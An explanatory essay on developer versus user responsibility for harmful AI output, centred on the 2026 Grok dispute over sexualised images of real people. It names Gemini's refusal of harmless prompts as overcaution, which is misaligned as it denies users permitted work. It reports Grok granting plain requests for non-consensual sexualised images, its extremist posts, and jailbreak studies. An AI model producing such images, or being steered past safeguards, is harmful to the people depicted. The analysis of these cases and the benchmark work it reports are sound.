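# Developer responsibility for misuse of general-purpose AI: user prompts and default behaviour

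## The Grok dispute and the parties to it

A general-purpose generative model is a computer program that a company trains on large amounts of text, images or both to produce new text, images or video on request. "General-purpose" means that the company did not build it for one job, so the same model may draft a letter, explain a tax form and retouch a photograph. Its output depends on the prompt, which is the words, images or other input a user gives it, and on the company's earlier choices about what to train the model on, which requests it should refuse and what filters to put around it. Those choices determine the model's default behaviour, meaning what it does with an ordinary request when nobody is trying to defeat its safeguards.

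A harmful output therefore has at least two human sources, the user who asked for it and the developer who set up a tool that produces such things on request. In January 2026 a public dispute broke out over how to hold the two to account for sexualised pictures of real people that users had made with Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI (later SpaceXAI, then SpaceX Super Intelligence, or SpaceXSI).

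### The parties

xAI is the developer: it builds Grok and decides how Grok behaves. X, the social network that used to be Twitter, is the distributing platform. The law firm CMS (2026), in *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes*, describes Grok as an assistant that xAI made for general use and that X then embedded in its network, which put it in front of a far larger audience. The user is the person who types the request. The person depicted is the one in the picture, who typed nothing and often learned of the image only after strangers had seen it.

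The developer and the platform are easy to confuse because xAI, which developed Grok, also owns X. India's technology ministry wrote to X about Grok as a service "developed by you", and Bellissens (2026), in *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance*, calls Grok a tool developed by X. It matters which of the two a complaint names, because some laws put duties on a platform and none on the company that built the model.

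Grok is not a party to the dispute, because an apology or any other output that a chatbot produces on request commits nobody. In early January, an apology circulated in Grok's name for an image of two young girls. Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids* (2026) pointed out that a user had asked Grok to write it and that xAI had posted no such apology.

### From the edit button to the January limits

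Grok could already make adult material before the dispute began. xAI had launched an image generator in 2025 with what it called a "spicy mode", and Musk promoted Grok as an edgier alternative to more restricted rivals, according to Chan (2026) in *Elon Musk’s Grok chatbot draws global backlash for generating sexualized images*.

In late December, X made it easier to edit other people's photographs by adding an "Edit Image" button to the pictures in its feed. Users could hover over a picture, type the change they wanted and get a new version from Grok in seconds. Users were complaining about the button by 24 December, and Musk advertised it on the 25th. PetaPixel's *X Users Have the Power to Edit Any Image Without Permission* (2025) noted that X had switched the feature on by default, offered no way to opt out, and did not notify people when someone edited their pictures. Users could also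 tag Grok's account under somebody's photograph and ask for an alteration, and the account would post the result publicly.

Accounts differ on when the surge began. *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026), by the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate, dates it to 29 December, shortly after Musk announced one-click editing. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) dates it to 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini. Both dates fall within about a week of the introduction of one-click editing. Users asked Grok to undress or sexualise women, and in some cases children, in photographs, and Grok's account published the results. Both sources estimate the number of these images in the millions.

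Musk's first public comment, on 2 January, included a laughing emoji, according to Harrison Dupré's (2026) timeline in *Live Coverage* for *Futurism*. The same day, Bloomberg Law's *Grok Sexual Images Draw Rebuke, France Flags Content as Illegal* (2026) reported that the images of minors appeared to break Grok's own acceptable use policy.

The argument centres on a reply Musk posted on 3 January to DogeDesigner, an X user who had defended Grok by comparing it to a pen. Musk wrote that anyone "using Grok to make illegal content" would "suffer the same consequences as if they upload illegal content". A second post that day read, "We're not kidding." IBTimes UK's *'Not Kidding' : Elon Musk Warns Twitter Users on Misusing AI* (2026) reproduces both posts with their date.

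X's official Safety account then quoted Musk's post and repeated its warning with a small addition, so that it covered anyone "using or prompting" Grok. Roboin's *Misuse of Grok image editing on X is surging* gives the order of the posts. The account also said that X takes illegal content down, bans the accounts responsible for good and cooperates with governments and police "as necessary", and it specifically mentioned child sexual abuse material (CSAM). ThePrint reported that X's Global Government Affairs account posted the same words.

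Read literally, the statement is only about users. It does not deny that xAI has responsibility or mention how Grok was set up. Critics thought it implied more. Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026) makes the complaint in its title, and a legal scholar writing in Ms. Magazine (2026) paraphrased X's position as blaming the platform's users instead of the company. That reading seems fair in context, though the words don't quite support it, because Musk was answering a post whose point was that the tool decides nothing, and X announced no change to Grok alongside the warning. The scholar could not tell what action, if any, X had taken against any user.

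Within a week, X imposed its first restriction, limiting image generation through Grok's account to paying subscribers. Conger and colleagues date the change to 8 January, most others to 9 January. The number of images fell sharply, but Nolan (2026) reported in *Fortune* that lawmakers and victims called the step "insulting" and "not effective". Their criticism is understandable, because subscribers could still get the same edits.

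On 14 January X went further and said it had stopped Grok's account from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing such as bikinis. This time the restriction covered all users, "including paid subscribers", as quoted by TechSpot (2026). X also promised to block the generation of such images in places where they are illegal. A day later, The Washington Times (2026) noted that several reports suggested the new limits were not yet working. The limits did not cover Grok's separate app and website, and Conger and colleagues found on 22 January that both still let users generate sexual content in private.

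Musk offered a second defence on 14 January. According to Deepfake Watch's *Blame the User, Not the Bot* (2026), he said that he knew of no naked images of minors from Grok ("Literally zero"), that Grok acts only on users' prompts and refuses illegal requests, and that if "adversarial hacking" of prompts sometimes has unexpected results, xAI fixes the bug at once. His post of 3 January had been about what would happen to users. Now he was claiming that the product works properly unless somebody attacks it, which is a claim about xAI's own work that evidence can count against. Chan had reported on 6 January that Grok would still put a woman in see-through swimwear in response to a short, plainly worded request, without any hacking.

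### Which party governments pursued

India and France moved first. On 2 January the Indian technology ministry gave X 72 hours to report on what it was doing, a deadline it later extended to 7 January, as Outlook Business reported in *Govt Extends Deadline for X to Submit Report on Grok AI*. The ministry's letter, quoted at length in The Tribune's *MeitY writes to X over "misuse of Grok AI" for obscene content*, told X to suspend or terminate the accounts of offending users and to review how Grok processes prompts, generates output and handles images. The ministry warned that if X failed in its duties, it would lose the exemption that Indian law gives online services from liability for what their users post. The ministry plainly regarded users as misusing Grok, but did not think their misuse cleared X of responsibility.

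French ministers reported the content to the public prosecutor that day and referred X to Arcom, the media regulator, for possibly failing to limit the spread of illegal material, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Government announced investigation into X over Grok-generated sexist and sexual content* (2026). The Paris prosecutor added sexual deepfakes (realistic fake images of real people) to an existing investigation of X. Malaysia's communications regulator announced on 3 January that it was investigating both X and individual X users. A week later Indonesia and then Malaysia blocked Grok, and both had restored access by early February.

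The British regulator Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation on 12 January. Ofcom (2026) said it would examine whether X had assessed the risk of illegal content before making significant changes to its service, taken proper steps to keep such content from people in the UK, and removed it quickly once aware of it. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. The European Commission opened its own investigation on 26 January. *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) describes a similar inquiry into Grok's introduction into X, including whether X sent the Commission a risk assessment before deployment.

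California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation into xAI, Grok's developer, on 14 January. He told The Markup (2026) and other outlets of an "avalanche" of reports about material that xAI had "produced and posted online". Two days later he sent xAI a letter demanding that it stop creating such images and stop "facilitating or aiding and abetting" their creation (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI*, 2026). Other state attorneys general joined in, alleging that xAI "purposely designed Grok with the capability to produce explicit material" before building it into X (D.C. Attorney General, *Attorney General Schwalb Demands That X Stop Flood*).

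None of these January steps was a ruling or a judgment on whether X or xAI was more at fault. The British and European investigations concern X because the statutes behind them regulate platforms.

### Five kinds of accountability

"Responsible" is doing several jobs in this argument, and people on both sides slide between them.

Moral blame is the loosest. To blame someone is to judge that they acted wrongly and deserve reproach for it, and no court has to agree. Breach of contract is much narrower. Users accept terms of service, and a user who breaks them may lose the account or face a lawsuit from the company. The person depicted made no promise to anyone by appearing in a photograph. (Some of them do have accounts, however. When Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, sued xAI on 15 January over Grok images of herself, xAI countersued, alleging a breach of its terms.)

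Civil liability is a legal duty to the person harmed, usually to pay compensation and sometimes to stop. Criminal liability means the state can punish the accused, and for serious offences it generally depends on what the accused knew or intended. Regulatory duty is an obligation that a statute places on a type of business, such as assessing risks before launching a feature. A company can breach such a duty without intending harm, and a regulator can establish the breach without identifying any user. Bonta's letter to xAI cites civil and criminal provisions in one sentence, which is normal for a demand letter but could easily mislead readers into thinking that both require the same proof.

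A developer can have one kind of responsibility without another, as the case of Grok's standalone app in Britain illustrates. In an update of 3 February, Ofcom (2026) explained that the Online Safety Act, the statute it was using against X, mostly does not cover images that a chatbot creates for one user without searching the internet or sharing the result with other users. Ofcom could therefore investigate X over images on the network, but not xAI over the creation of illegal images in the standalone app, where xAI had no regulatory duty that Ofcom could enforce. xAI may still have done wrong, and a woman whose picture somebody had altered in the app might still have been able to sue. xAI also faced another regulator, because Britain's data protection authority opened an investigation that day into how X and xAI had developed and deployed Grok.

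The law was just as uneven for users of the same app. In Britain it was already a crime to possess a sexual image of a child, whether real or generated, or to share an intimate image of an adult without consent. Creating or requesting such an image of an adult without consent became an offence only on 6 February, so someone who made one in January and showed it to nobody had wronged the woman in it but had not committed that offence.

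### What the user's responsibility does to the developer's

Hardly anyone in the dispute denies that a user who asks for an abusive image is responsible for asking. The parties disagree about how this affects the developer's responsibility. For a single image made from one user's plainly worded prompt in the first days of January, there are three possible answers. The user's responsibility might replace xAI's, so that xAI no longer has to answer for how Grok responds once a free adult has made the request. It might reduce xAI's, so that both answer for the image but xAI answers for less than if Grok had produced it unasked. Or it might leave xAI's unchanged. On that view, the user answers fully for the request and xAI answers fully for having set Grok up to grant it, because blame is not a fixed quantity they have to divide.

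The answer can differ among the five kinds of accountability. A contract can make the user bear the cost rather than xAI, but it will not bind the person depicted if she never agreed to it. A criminal court may convict the user and find that nobody at xAI had the knowledge the offence requires, while a regulator fines the platform for failing to carry out a risk assessment.

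## What the prompt contributes and what the tool contributes

On 14 January, Musk said that Grok refuses illegal requests and goes wrong only when somebody attacks it. This is a claim about Grok's default behaviour, and testing it requires a more exact definition of "default behaviour" than most people in the argument were using.

A tool's default behaviour is the rate at which it produces each kind of output for a given request, under the settings its developer has chosen, when the user is not trying to get round the safeguards. It is a rate because generative models involve chance, so the same request can produce a picture on one attempt and a refusal on the next. A single screenshot therefore shows little more than that the rate is above zero.

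For a response to count as default behaviour, the request has to be ordinary, meaning that the user asks openly, even if the request is indecent. Somebody who types "put her in a bikini" under a stranger's photograph has made an ordinary request, because the wording hides nothing. Pressing a button that the developer put on the screen is ordinary use too. Default behaviour is also specific to one product at one date. In late January, Grok's account on X and Grok's own app had quite different limits, although they shared a name.

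### The choices behind an output

A developer first decides what to train the model on. Leaving material out makes some outputs harder to get but doesn't rule them out. A model that has learned what naked bodies look like and, separately, what a celebrity looks like may be able to combine the two, even if its training data contained no nude pictures of that celebrity. Tech Times UK's *Grok Allegedly Trained on Child Abuse Images* (2026) reports on a lawsuit alleging that xAI trained Grok on images of child abuse and deliberately engineered it to produce explicit material that would keep users engaged.

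The developer then trains the model to refuse certain requests by giving it examples of them until it also refuses similar ones. Without enough of this training, the model complies with nearly any request, but too much makes it refuse harmless ones.

The developer then writes standing instructions, usually called a system prompt, which the software places ahead of every conversation and which users normally don't see. These are easy to edit, and an edit affects every user at once. When xAI found two faults in Grok 4 in July 2025, it changed the prompts to address them (Willison, 2025).

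Some image tools also rewrite the user's request before generating an image. A language model might turn "a woman at the beach" into a paragraph that specifies her age, her pose and what she is wearing. The user did not choose those details and may never see the rewritten request. Rewriting can also make a request safer, for instance by removing a real person's name.

In a preset mode, the user taps a label such as "fun" or "spicy" instead of describing what they want, and the developer has already decided what the label will do.

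An input filter checks the request and any attached photograph before the model runs, and an output filter checks the finished picture and can block it. In *Grok Unleashed*, a study for the research group AI Forensics, Bouchaud (2026) judged Grok's input filtering insufficient because users had obtained extremist propaganda images by asking for them directly.

The developer, or the platform offering the tool, also decides who may use it, through age checks, payment and limits on the number of requests. X's restriction of 9 January was one such decision. It changed who could make requests, which is different from changing how the tool responded to them. In AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), verified users account for 22% of the images before that date and virtually all of them afterwards.

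Finally, somebody decides where the output goes. Most chatbots show a picture only to the person who requested it, but Grok's account on X posted its pictures publicly. Bouchaud found that 95.3% of the posts mentioning the account were replies, and that in 97.5% of those replies the person calling on Grok was not the author of the original post. An altered picture would thus typically appear under somebody else's post, and the user did not have to do anything further to publish it. (Whether publishing results or rewriting prompts makes a company the maker of the content in law is a separate matter.)

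A developer that never thinks about one of these settings has still chosen it, because leaving out an output filter, for example, affects how the tool behaves.

### How much of the harm the user asked for

Episodes of harmful output differ in how much of the harm was already in the request. Four cases cover most of the range:

- The tool produces harm that nobody asked for.
- The user makes a vague request, and the tool adds the harm.
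- The user plainly asks for something harmful, and the tool delivers it.
- The tool produces the harm only after circumvention, meaning that the user has deliberately disguised or worded the request to defeat the safeguards.

Google's Gemini produced a fairly clear example of unrequested harm in February 2024, though the harm was mostly offence and embarrassment. According to Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'*, the image generator produced historically inaccurate pictures featuring people of various ethnicities, often leaving out white people. Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people, and Raghavan (2024) apologised for the company in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*.

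Google traced the fault to its own work. Engadget's *Google explains why Gemini's image generation feature overcorrected for diversity* quotes Raghavan's explanation that Google had tuned the model to depict varied groups of people but had not allowed for "cases that should clearly not show a range". The model had also become far more cautious than Google intended and was refusing harmless prompts. The remedies that Michigan Public (2024) quotes, such as better launch processes and more testing, were all for Google to carry out, and none involved users changing their prompts.

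Grok had similar failures in 2025. In May it brought up "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked about other subjects, and xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's standing instructions. In July, users who asked Grok 4 for its surname could get the answer "MechaHitler". According to the xAI statement that Willison quotes, the model had no surname, searched the internet for one and found a viral meme. Asking for a surname does not suggest that answer, so these replies belong with the unrequested harms.

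The extremist posts that Grok's X account made in the same month are harder to attribute to either the prompts or the tool, partly because xAI's explanation kept changing. In its first statement, which CBS News quotes, xAI said that it had acted to block hate speech before Grok posts and mentioned places "where training could be improved". The next day Musk wrote, in a post that PolitiFact (2025) also reproduces, that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and "too eager to please and be manipulated", which moves some of the blame to the users. A few days later, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), xAI said that an update on 7 July had accidentally restored a set of old instructions, which stayed live for 16 hours. One told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct.

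If the third account is right, a user who sent the same prompt two days earlier would probably have received a different reply. Musk's explanation also does not clear xAI of responsibility. The developer sets how readily a model goes along with its users, through refusal training and standing instructions, so "too compliant" describes a fault in the tool even where users were trying to provoke it.

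The August 2025 report about Grok's video generator is usually described as a case of unrequested harm. In The Verge's *Grok’s ‘spicy’ video setting instantly made me Taylor Swift nude deepfakes* (2025), a journalist asked for pictures of "Taylor Swift celebrating Coachella with the boys", opened one in which the singer was clothed, and chose the "spicy" preset to turn it into a video. The video showed Swift undressing. In BBC News' *Elon Musk's AI accused of making explicit AI Taylor Swift videos*, law professor Clare McGlynn said that the tool had done this "without prompting" and that the misogyny was "by design". The BBC could not independently verify the results.

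The journalist did select "spicy", so "without prompting" is not quite right, and anyone who selects it for a picture of a real woman presumably expects something suggestive. But the label does not specify nudity, and some of The Verge's other clips only showed Swift swaying or gesturing at her clothes. The episode is best classed as a case where the tool added harm to a vague request. When the journalist typed a request for nude pictures, the tool returned blank squares, so xAI had a working block for nudity in still images but had not extended it to the video preset. xAI's acceptable use policy banned pornographic likenesses of people.

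Most of the harm that researchers documented in January 2026 came from plain requests. Common words in the prompts that Bouchaud collected included "her", "put", "remove" and "bikini". AI Forensics states that users "did not need to circumvent the system", and Fedorczyk (2026), in *Expert Comment*, also describes images made in response to simple requests. These accounts are hard to reconcile with Musk's references to adversarial hacking.

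However, some prompts do circumvent safeguards. In July 2026 the security firm Mindgard showed that a specially built prompt could get sexual and violent images out of Grok. Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026) reports that Grok repeatedly refused when Axios tried the same prompt, and that Mindgard said repeated attempts could eventually succeed. Mindgard had earlier obtained more realistic graphic images from ChatGPT, so the weakness was not limited to xAI. Musk's defence fits this episode much better than the January images.

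### Changing one thing at a time

Sorting episodes by what the user asked for measures only the user's contribution. To measure the tool's contribution, researchers can keep the prompt fixed and change the tool, either by sending the same request to a rival product or to the same product before and after the developer changes a setting. If the results differ by more than chance would explain, the wording of the request cannot be the reason. Researchers can then keep the tool fixed and change the prompt, or send no prompt at all.

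Suppose that neither tool A nor tool B makes abusive images unless a user asks for one. If 100 people send both tools the same request for such an image, tool A fulfils it 82 times and tool B 3 times.

| Abusive images produced | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| 100 abusive requests | 82 | 3 |
| No abusive requests | 0 | 0 |

Without the requests, tool A would have produced none of its 82 images, so the requests account for 100% of them. If the same requests had gone to tool B, 79 of those images would not have been produced (assuming that the three requests B fulfils are among the 82 that A fulfils). Tool A's settings therefore account for 79/82 of the images, or about 96%, which brings the total of the two shares to 196%.

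Shares of this kind are only certain to add up to 100% when no outcome depends on both causes. Here, 79 of the images needed both an abusive request and tool A's settings, so each counts towards both the request's share and the tool's. Proving that the user's request was necessary therefore does not show that the tool's settings were unnecessary.

Shares that add up to the total require an extra rule. The starting point is tool B with no requests. If the requests are added first, the count rises from 0 to 3, and switching to tool A then raises it to 82, so the tool gets credit for 79 images. If the switch comes first, the count stays at 0 until the requests are added, so the requests get credit for all 82. Averaging over both orders, a method from the economist Lloyd Shapley, gives 42.5 images to the requests and 39.5 to the tool. These shares add up to 82, but they depend on the decision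 to average, and no experiment could show that averaging is the right way to split the total.

The 96% also depends on the choice of tool B. Compared with a tool that fulfils 70 of the 100 requests, tool A's settings would account for only 12 of its 82 images, about 15%. A developer therefore looks better when its rivals fulfil more of these requests. Whether that is fair depends on what safeguards the developer owed, which counting images cannot establish.

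### What the January counts measured

The best-known figures on Grok are counts of its outputs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate randomly sampled 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok's image feature produced on X between 29 December and 8 January. An AI classifier helped it label 12,995 of them (65%) as sexualised, which scales up to about 3 million. The Center also identified 101 sexualised images of people who appeared to be children, or about 23,000 when scaled up.

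The 65% figure depends heavily on the definition of "sexualised", which covers photorealistic pictures of a person in a sexual position or situation, pictures suggesting sexual fluids, and pictures of a person in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing. An ordinary beach photograph could therefore count. The sample is so large that sampling error is less than one percentage point either way, but a narrower definition could lower the figure by much more. The estimate for children is less certain because it rests on 101 images, and sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000.

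The Center did not examine the prompts or the original photographs, so its count cannot show how many of the people pictured had consented, whether an original was already sexualised, or what the user had asked for. The count does establish that Grok routinely produced such images on an enormous scale, which is evidence about its default behaviour. Calculating the rate at which Grok fulfilled requests would also require a count of the refusals.

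Conger and colleagues used a different method and got a lower figure. They ran two AI models over 525,000 images that Grok posted from 1 to 7 January, one to find women and the other to find sexual content, and checked a selection by hand. They conservatively estimated that at least 41% of the 4.4 million images Grok posted between 31 December and 8 January, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. They found that Grok had posted only 311,762 images in total in the nine days before 31 December.

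That is a fourteenfold rise, and it is tempting to credit it all to the tool. But the edit button was already there for much of the earlier period, and Musk's bikini picture, along with the publicity that followed, brought in a crowd of new users. Some of the rise is extra demand. (Musk and X did a good deal to create the demand, which bears on their responsibility but isn't part of how Grok responded to a given prompt.)

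Some users would surely have gone to one of the existing "nudifying" services if Grok had refused them, as a defender of xAI could point out, but a comparison from Conger and colleagues makes it hard to believe that most would have. One of the largest forums for sexual deepfakes hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023, and Grok produced many times that number of images in nine days. The comparison is rough, because videos take more work than still pictures.

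AI Forensics compared Grok's output before and after X's restrictions. Around half of the images in its sample from 25 December to 1 January showed people in minimal attire, and by 13 and 14 January the share was below 10%. AI Forensics takes the drop as a sign that X had added some safeguards, which is plausible. However, the limit to paying subscribers had also changed who was making requests, and public anger may have put some users off, so the drop alone doesn't show how much any safeguards contributed.

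### The Reuters tests

Reuters came closer to a proper comparison because its reporters wrote the prompts themselves. For *Exclusive-Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026), nine reporters tested the Grok chatbot after X had announced its curbs. They uploaded photographs of themselves and one another, fully clothed, and asked Grok to put the subject in sexually provocative or humiliating poses. They often added an invented story in which the subject had not agreed. The Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* gives the detailed results.

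In the first batch, from 14 to 16 January, Grok produced sexualised images in 45 of 55 attempts, or 82%. In 31 of those 45 cases the reporter had warned that the subject was particularly vulnerable, and in 17 the reporter had said the pictures would be used to degrade the person. In a second batch, on 27 and 28 January, Grok produced sexualised images in 29 of 43 attempts, or 67%. The reporters also ran identical or near-identical prompts through ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama, which all declined every time.

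Roughly the same prompts worked most of the time in Grok and never in the other tools tested. This is the strongest evidence available that Grok's settings made a large difference to what users got in January. It also weakens the claim that a tool can't distinguish abusive requests from innocent ones, since the reporter had explicitly described the abuse in many of the prompts.

Nine journalists invented the test scenarios, so 82% is not the rate at which Grok granted requests in general. The reporters did not ask for full nudity or explicit sex acts, and Grok did not produce any, so the tests don't show how it would have handled such requests. Reuters counted an attempt as a failure whether Grok objected, returned an error message or drew a different person. Grok called the request inappropriate in only seven cases, so some of the other failures may have had nothing to do with safeguards.

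The fall from 82% to 67% is weak evidence of improvement, because a gap that size between batches this small would appear about one time in ten even if nothing had changed. The Independent's report notes that Reuters could not tell whether the cause was a change to the model, a change of policy or randomness. xAI did not say what, if anything, it had changed, and repeatedly replied "Legacy Media Lies".

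Reports of harmful output continued well after these tests. Hutchinson (2026), in *X continues to host CSAM content*, reports that the Canadian Centre for Child Protection found in September that Grok had enabled users to generate CSAM. That would be a failure of default behaviour if those users simply asked for the material, but not if they had to work round the safeguards.

### Ordinary and adversarial prompts

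Researchers can measure the effect of a jailbreak, a technique for circumventing a model's safeguards, by sending the model the same harmful request with and without it. The newest large test of this kind comes from MLCommons, a consortium that publishes benchmarks for AI systems. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) gave eight text models 264 prompts, 24 in each of eleven hazard categories, first as written and then disguised with known jailbreaks. An automated judge marked each reply as safe or unsafe.

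The share of unsafe replies rose from 11.08% on the plain prompts to 18.65% on the disguised ones. The increase, 7.57 percentage points, is what the researchers call the resilience gap. About one plain prompt in nine got an unsafe reply with no trickery at all, and the plain rate was already around three-fifths of the rate under attack. The pattern differed a lot between hazards:

| Hazard | Unsafe replies, plain prompt | Unsafe replies, disguised prompt |
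|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 1.56% | 16.67% |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 3.65% | 17.85% |
| Child sexual exploitation | 5.21% | 14.78% |
| Hate | 17.71% | 21.79% |
| Sexual content | 20.31% | 17.67% |

For violent crimes, circumvention accounts for nearly all of the unsafe replies, so a developer could fairly say that its models are safe unless somebody attacks them. For sexual content, disguising the prompts did not increase unsafe replies. Models already gave unsafe replies to a fifth of the plain prompts, so an attacker had fewer refusals to overcome. Musk's defence could therefore be true of one kind of harm and false of another in the same product.

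Maple and colleagues acknowledge that their automated judge is weak. Measured against human labels, it passed 16.4% of hazardous replies as safe and flagged 37.9% of safe replies as unsafe. The second figure can't hold across the whole benchmark, because the overall unsafe rate would then have been higher than the reported 18.65%. Still, these errors are a good reason to treat the benchmark's percentages as approximate and the small differences between them as possibly meaningless.

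The benchmark also covers only text, and only models that developers release for others to run. It does not include Grok. The researchers chose the prompts partly by how models responded to them in earlier screening, so the 11.08% figure does not measure how often ordinary users get unsafe replies.

Individual models varied even more than hazards did. The three smaller models did about 21 points worse under attack on average, while three of the five larger ones (Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6) gave fewer unsafe replies to disguised prompts than to plain ones. The results do not show whether those three recognised the disguise, failed to understand the disguised request, or gave replies that the judge misread.

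Other benchmarks also suggest that resisting attacks and refusing plain requests are separate abilities. In an earlier MLCommons test, none of 39 models scored as well under attack as on ordinary safety prompts. *ForesightSafety Bench* (2026) found that adversarial prompts changed the models' rankings. Meta's Llama models looked robust under direct requests but failed several times to many times as often under attack, while Anthropic's Claude models stayed robust and sometimes did better. A developer's success in blocking attacks is therefore weak evidence about what its tool does when a user simply asks.

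## Treating generated content like uploaded content: what follows for the user

However readily a tool grants a harmful request, somebody made the request, and Musk's post of 3 January was about that person. The post likened making illegal content with Grok to uploading it, which suggests a short argument:

1. People who upload illegal content are answerable for it.
2. Prompting a tool to make illegal content is like uploading it in every way that matters.
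3. So people who prompt a tool to make illegal content are as answerable as people who upload it.

The first premise is uncontroversial and the conclusion follows, so the argument depends on the second premise. But the conclusion concerns only the user. To clear xAI as well, the argument would need a further premise that only one party can be responsible for an image. Musk did not state that premise, and the comparison with uploading gives it little support. Many countries shield hosts, meaning services that store or pass on what others supply, from liability for their users' uploads. Those protections would be unnecessary if the uploader's responsibility automatically cancelled everyone else's.

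"Same consequences" is also ambiguous. Ars Technica took X's version of the warning to mean account suspensions and possible legal trouble. X controls suspensions, so it can treat uploaded and generated pictures alike. According to *Grok, 'Censorship,' & the Collapse of Accountability* (DiResta and Szóka, 2026), it did suspend some users, notably people whose Grok images were CSAM or close to it. X can't impose legal penalties, which depend on what each country has made a crime, so that part of the warning may be true in some countries and false in others.

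### Where the likeness holds and where it fails

Unlike an uploader, who already has the file and can look at it, a prompter has only a description and may get less than they asked for or something worse. Someone who asks for a clothed picture and receives a nude one did not intend the nudity, but keeping or sharing the picture after seeing it is a separate choice. This difference excuses few of the people who used Grok in January, because most of the documented requests were unambiguous.

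A prompter's state of mind is in one respect easier to prove than an uploader's. People caught with an illegal file sometimes say they didn't know what was in it. A prompter has written down what they wanted, often several times, and the developer may have kept the prompts.

Uploading also spreads material, whereas a generated picture may never leave the user's phone, though it can leak. The person depicted might not learn that it exists. Some people would say that she has then suffered no harm, and others that using her likeness this way wrongs her whether or not she finds out. Legislatures also disagree about this.

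Grok's account on X mostly removed the difference between generating a picture and uploading one, because it published its pictures automatically. Salvaggio (2026), in *Why Musk is Culpable in Grok's Undressing Disaster*, contrasts it with Photoshop and most other image generators, which leave publishing to the user. An uploader can look at a file and decide not to post it, whereas the person tagging Grok asked it to publish a picture that nobody had yet seen. That seems, if anything, more reckless than uploading.

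The comparison also understates the prompter's responsibility, because generating a picture creates a new one instead of recirculating an existing one, and the person shown may never have posed for anything like it. Generating pictures takes no skill and very little time, whereas an uploader has to find each file. Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok’s CSAM Problem, Sues a User* (2026) quotes a lawsuit against xAI alleging that a man used Grok to turn one photograph of a child into more than 7,000 abusive images.

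### A photocopier, a photo lab and a commissioned drawing

Someone who photocopies an illegal picture, knowing what it shows, is plainly as answerable as an uploader, because the machine adds nothing to the content. If Grok worked the same way, the second premise would be close to obvious. But a user who asked Grok to undress a woman supplied a photograph of her clothed and received a picture that had not existed before, which copying can't account for.

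A photo lab is a slightly closer comparison. A customer who hands over a roll of film has not seen the prints, just as a user writing a prompt has not seen the output. But the customer took the photographs that the lab develops, and so has a good idea of what they show. The comparison is mainly useful for showing that needing somebody else's equipment is no excuse. The customer is responsible for taking an abusive photograph whether or not the lab's staff look at the prints.

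The best analogy for generating content is commissioning a drawing. A customer describes the picture they want, perhaps supplies a photograph to work from, and leaves the rest to the artist. The customer is responsible for what they asked for, and less responsible for anything the artist added. If the artist refuses an improper request, the customer has still done something wrong by asking, even though no picture exists. Uploading has no equivalent, because it requires an existing file.

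A customer can also commit a crime by receiving a drawing someone else made. In *United States v. Eddie Seaton*, a US jury convicted a man of receiving obscene anime images of children, and the appeals court rejected the argument that the images were protected because no real child appeared in them. A person who asks for such a picture and gets it therefore can't defend themselves by saying they didn't draw it.

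Commissioning a picture differs from prompting Grok for one because the artist is a second adult who understands the request and agrees to it. Grok is software, so nobody makes that decision for each picture. The commission is still evidence against the premise that only one party can be responsible, since few people would excuse the artist because the customer had asked.

### Creating, requesting and sharing in England and Wales

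The law of England and Wales covered the sharing of intimate deepfakes before it covered their creation. The Online Safety Act 2023 made it an offence to share, or threaten to share, an intimate image without consent, and explicitly included deepfakes, as the law firm Kingsley Napley explains. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 added two offences that do not require sharing, both in force since 6 February 2026.

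A person commits the first offence by intentionally creating a "purported intimate image" of someone else without their consent and without reasonably believing that they consent. The image must look like a photograph or film and appear to show an adult in an intimate state. Because the creation must be intentional, a user who asked for something innocent and received nudity would not be guilty.

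The other new offence is requesting such an image. A person commits it by making the request, whether or not anybody creates the image and wherever in the world the recipient is. It also covers asking for a particular detail in an image somebody else has requested, so someone who joins a thread to suggest a more revealing pose could commit it. Conduct that could reasonably be taken as a request, such as accepting an offer, also counts. Either offence carries up to six months in prison under present sentencing rules, a fine, or both. The accused may argue that they had a reasonable excuse.

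There is a wrinkle for chatbots. The statute defines a request as one directed to a person or persons, or made available to them. A public reply that tags Grok fits easily, because other people can read it. A private prompt in Grok's app is harder to place, since Grok is not a person, although a prosecutor might argue that the user was addressing the company behind it. If Grok complies, the offence of creating probably covers the user anyway. If it refuses, the user may have committed neither offence. (The general law of attempt doesn't help the prosecutor, because it does not extend to offences that only magistrates can try.)

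In January 2026, the Internet Watch Foundation reported finding sexual images of girls aged 11 to 13 that appeared to come from Grok (*AI tool Grok used to create child sexual abuse imagery, watchdog says*). Its analysts said the images would count as child sexual abuse material under UK law, which already made it a crime to make, possess or share such images.

### Adults' images in US federal law

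U.S. Congress' *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) punishes anyone who uses an online service to "knowingly publish" a "digital forgery" of an identifiable person, but it does not punish creating one privately. A digital forgery is an intimate image, made or altered by technical means, that a reasonable person could not tell from a real one. If it shows an adult, the prosecutor must also prove that the adult did not consent to publication and had not voluntarily exposed what it shows in a public or commercial setting, that the matter is not of public concern, and that the publisher intended or caused harm. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the person depicted is a minor.

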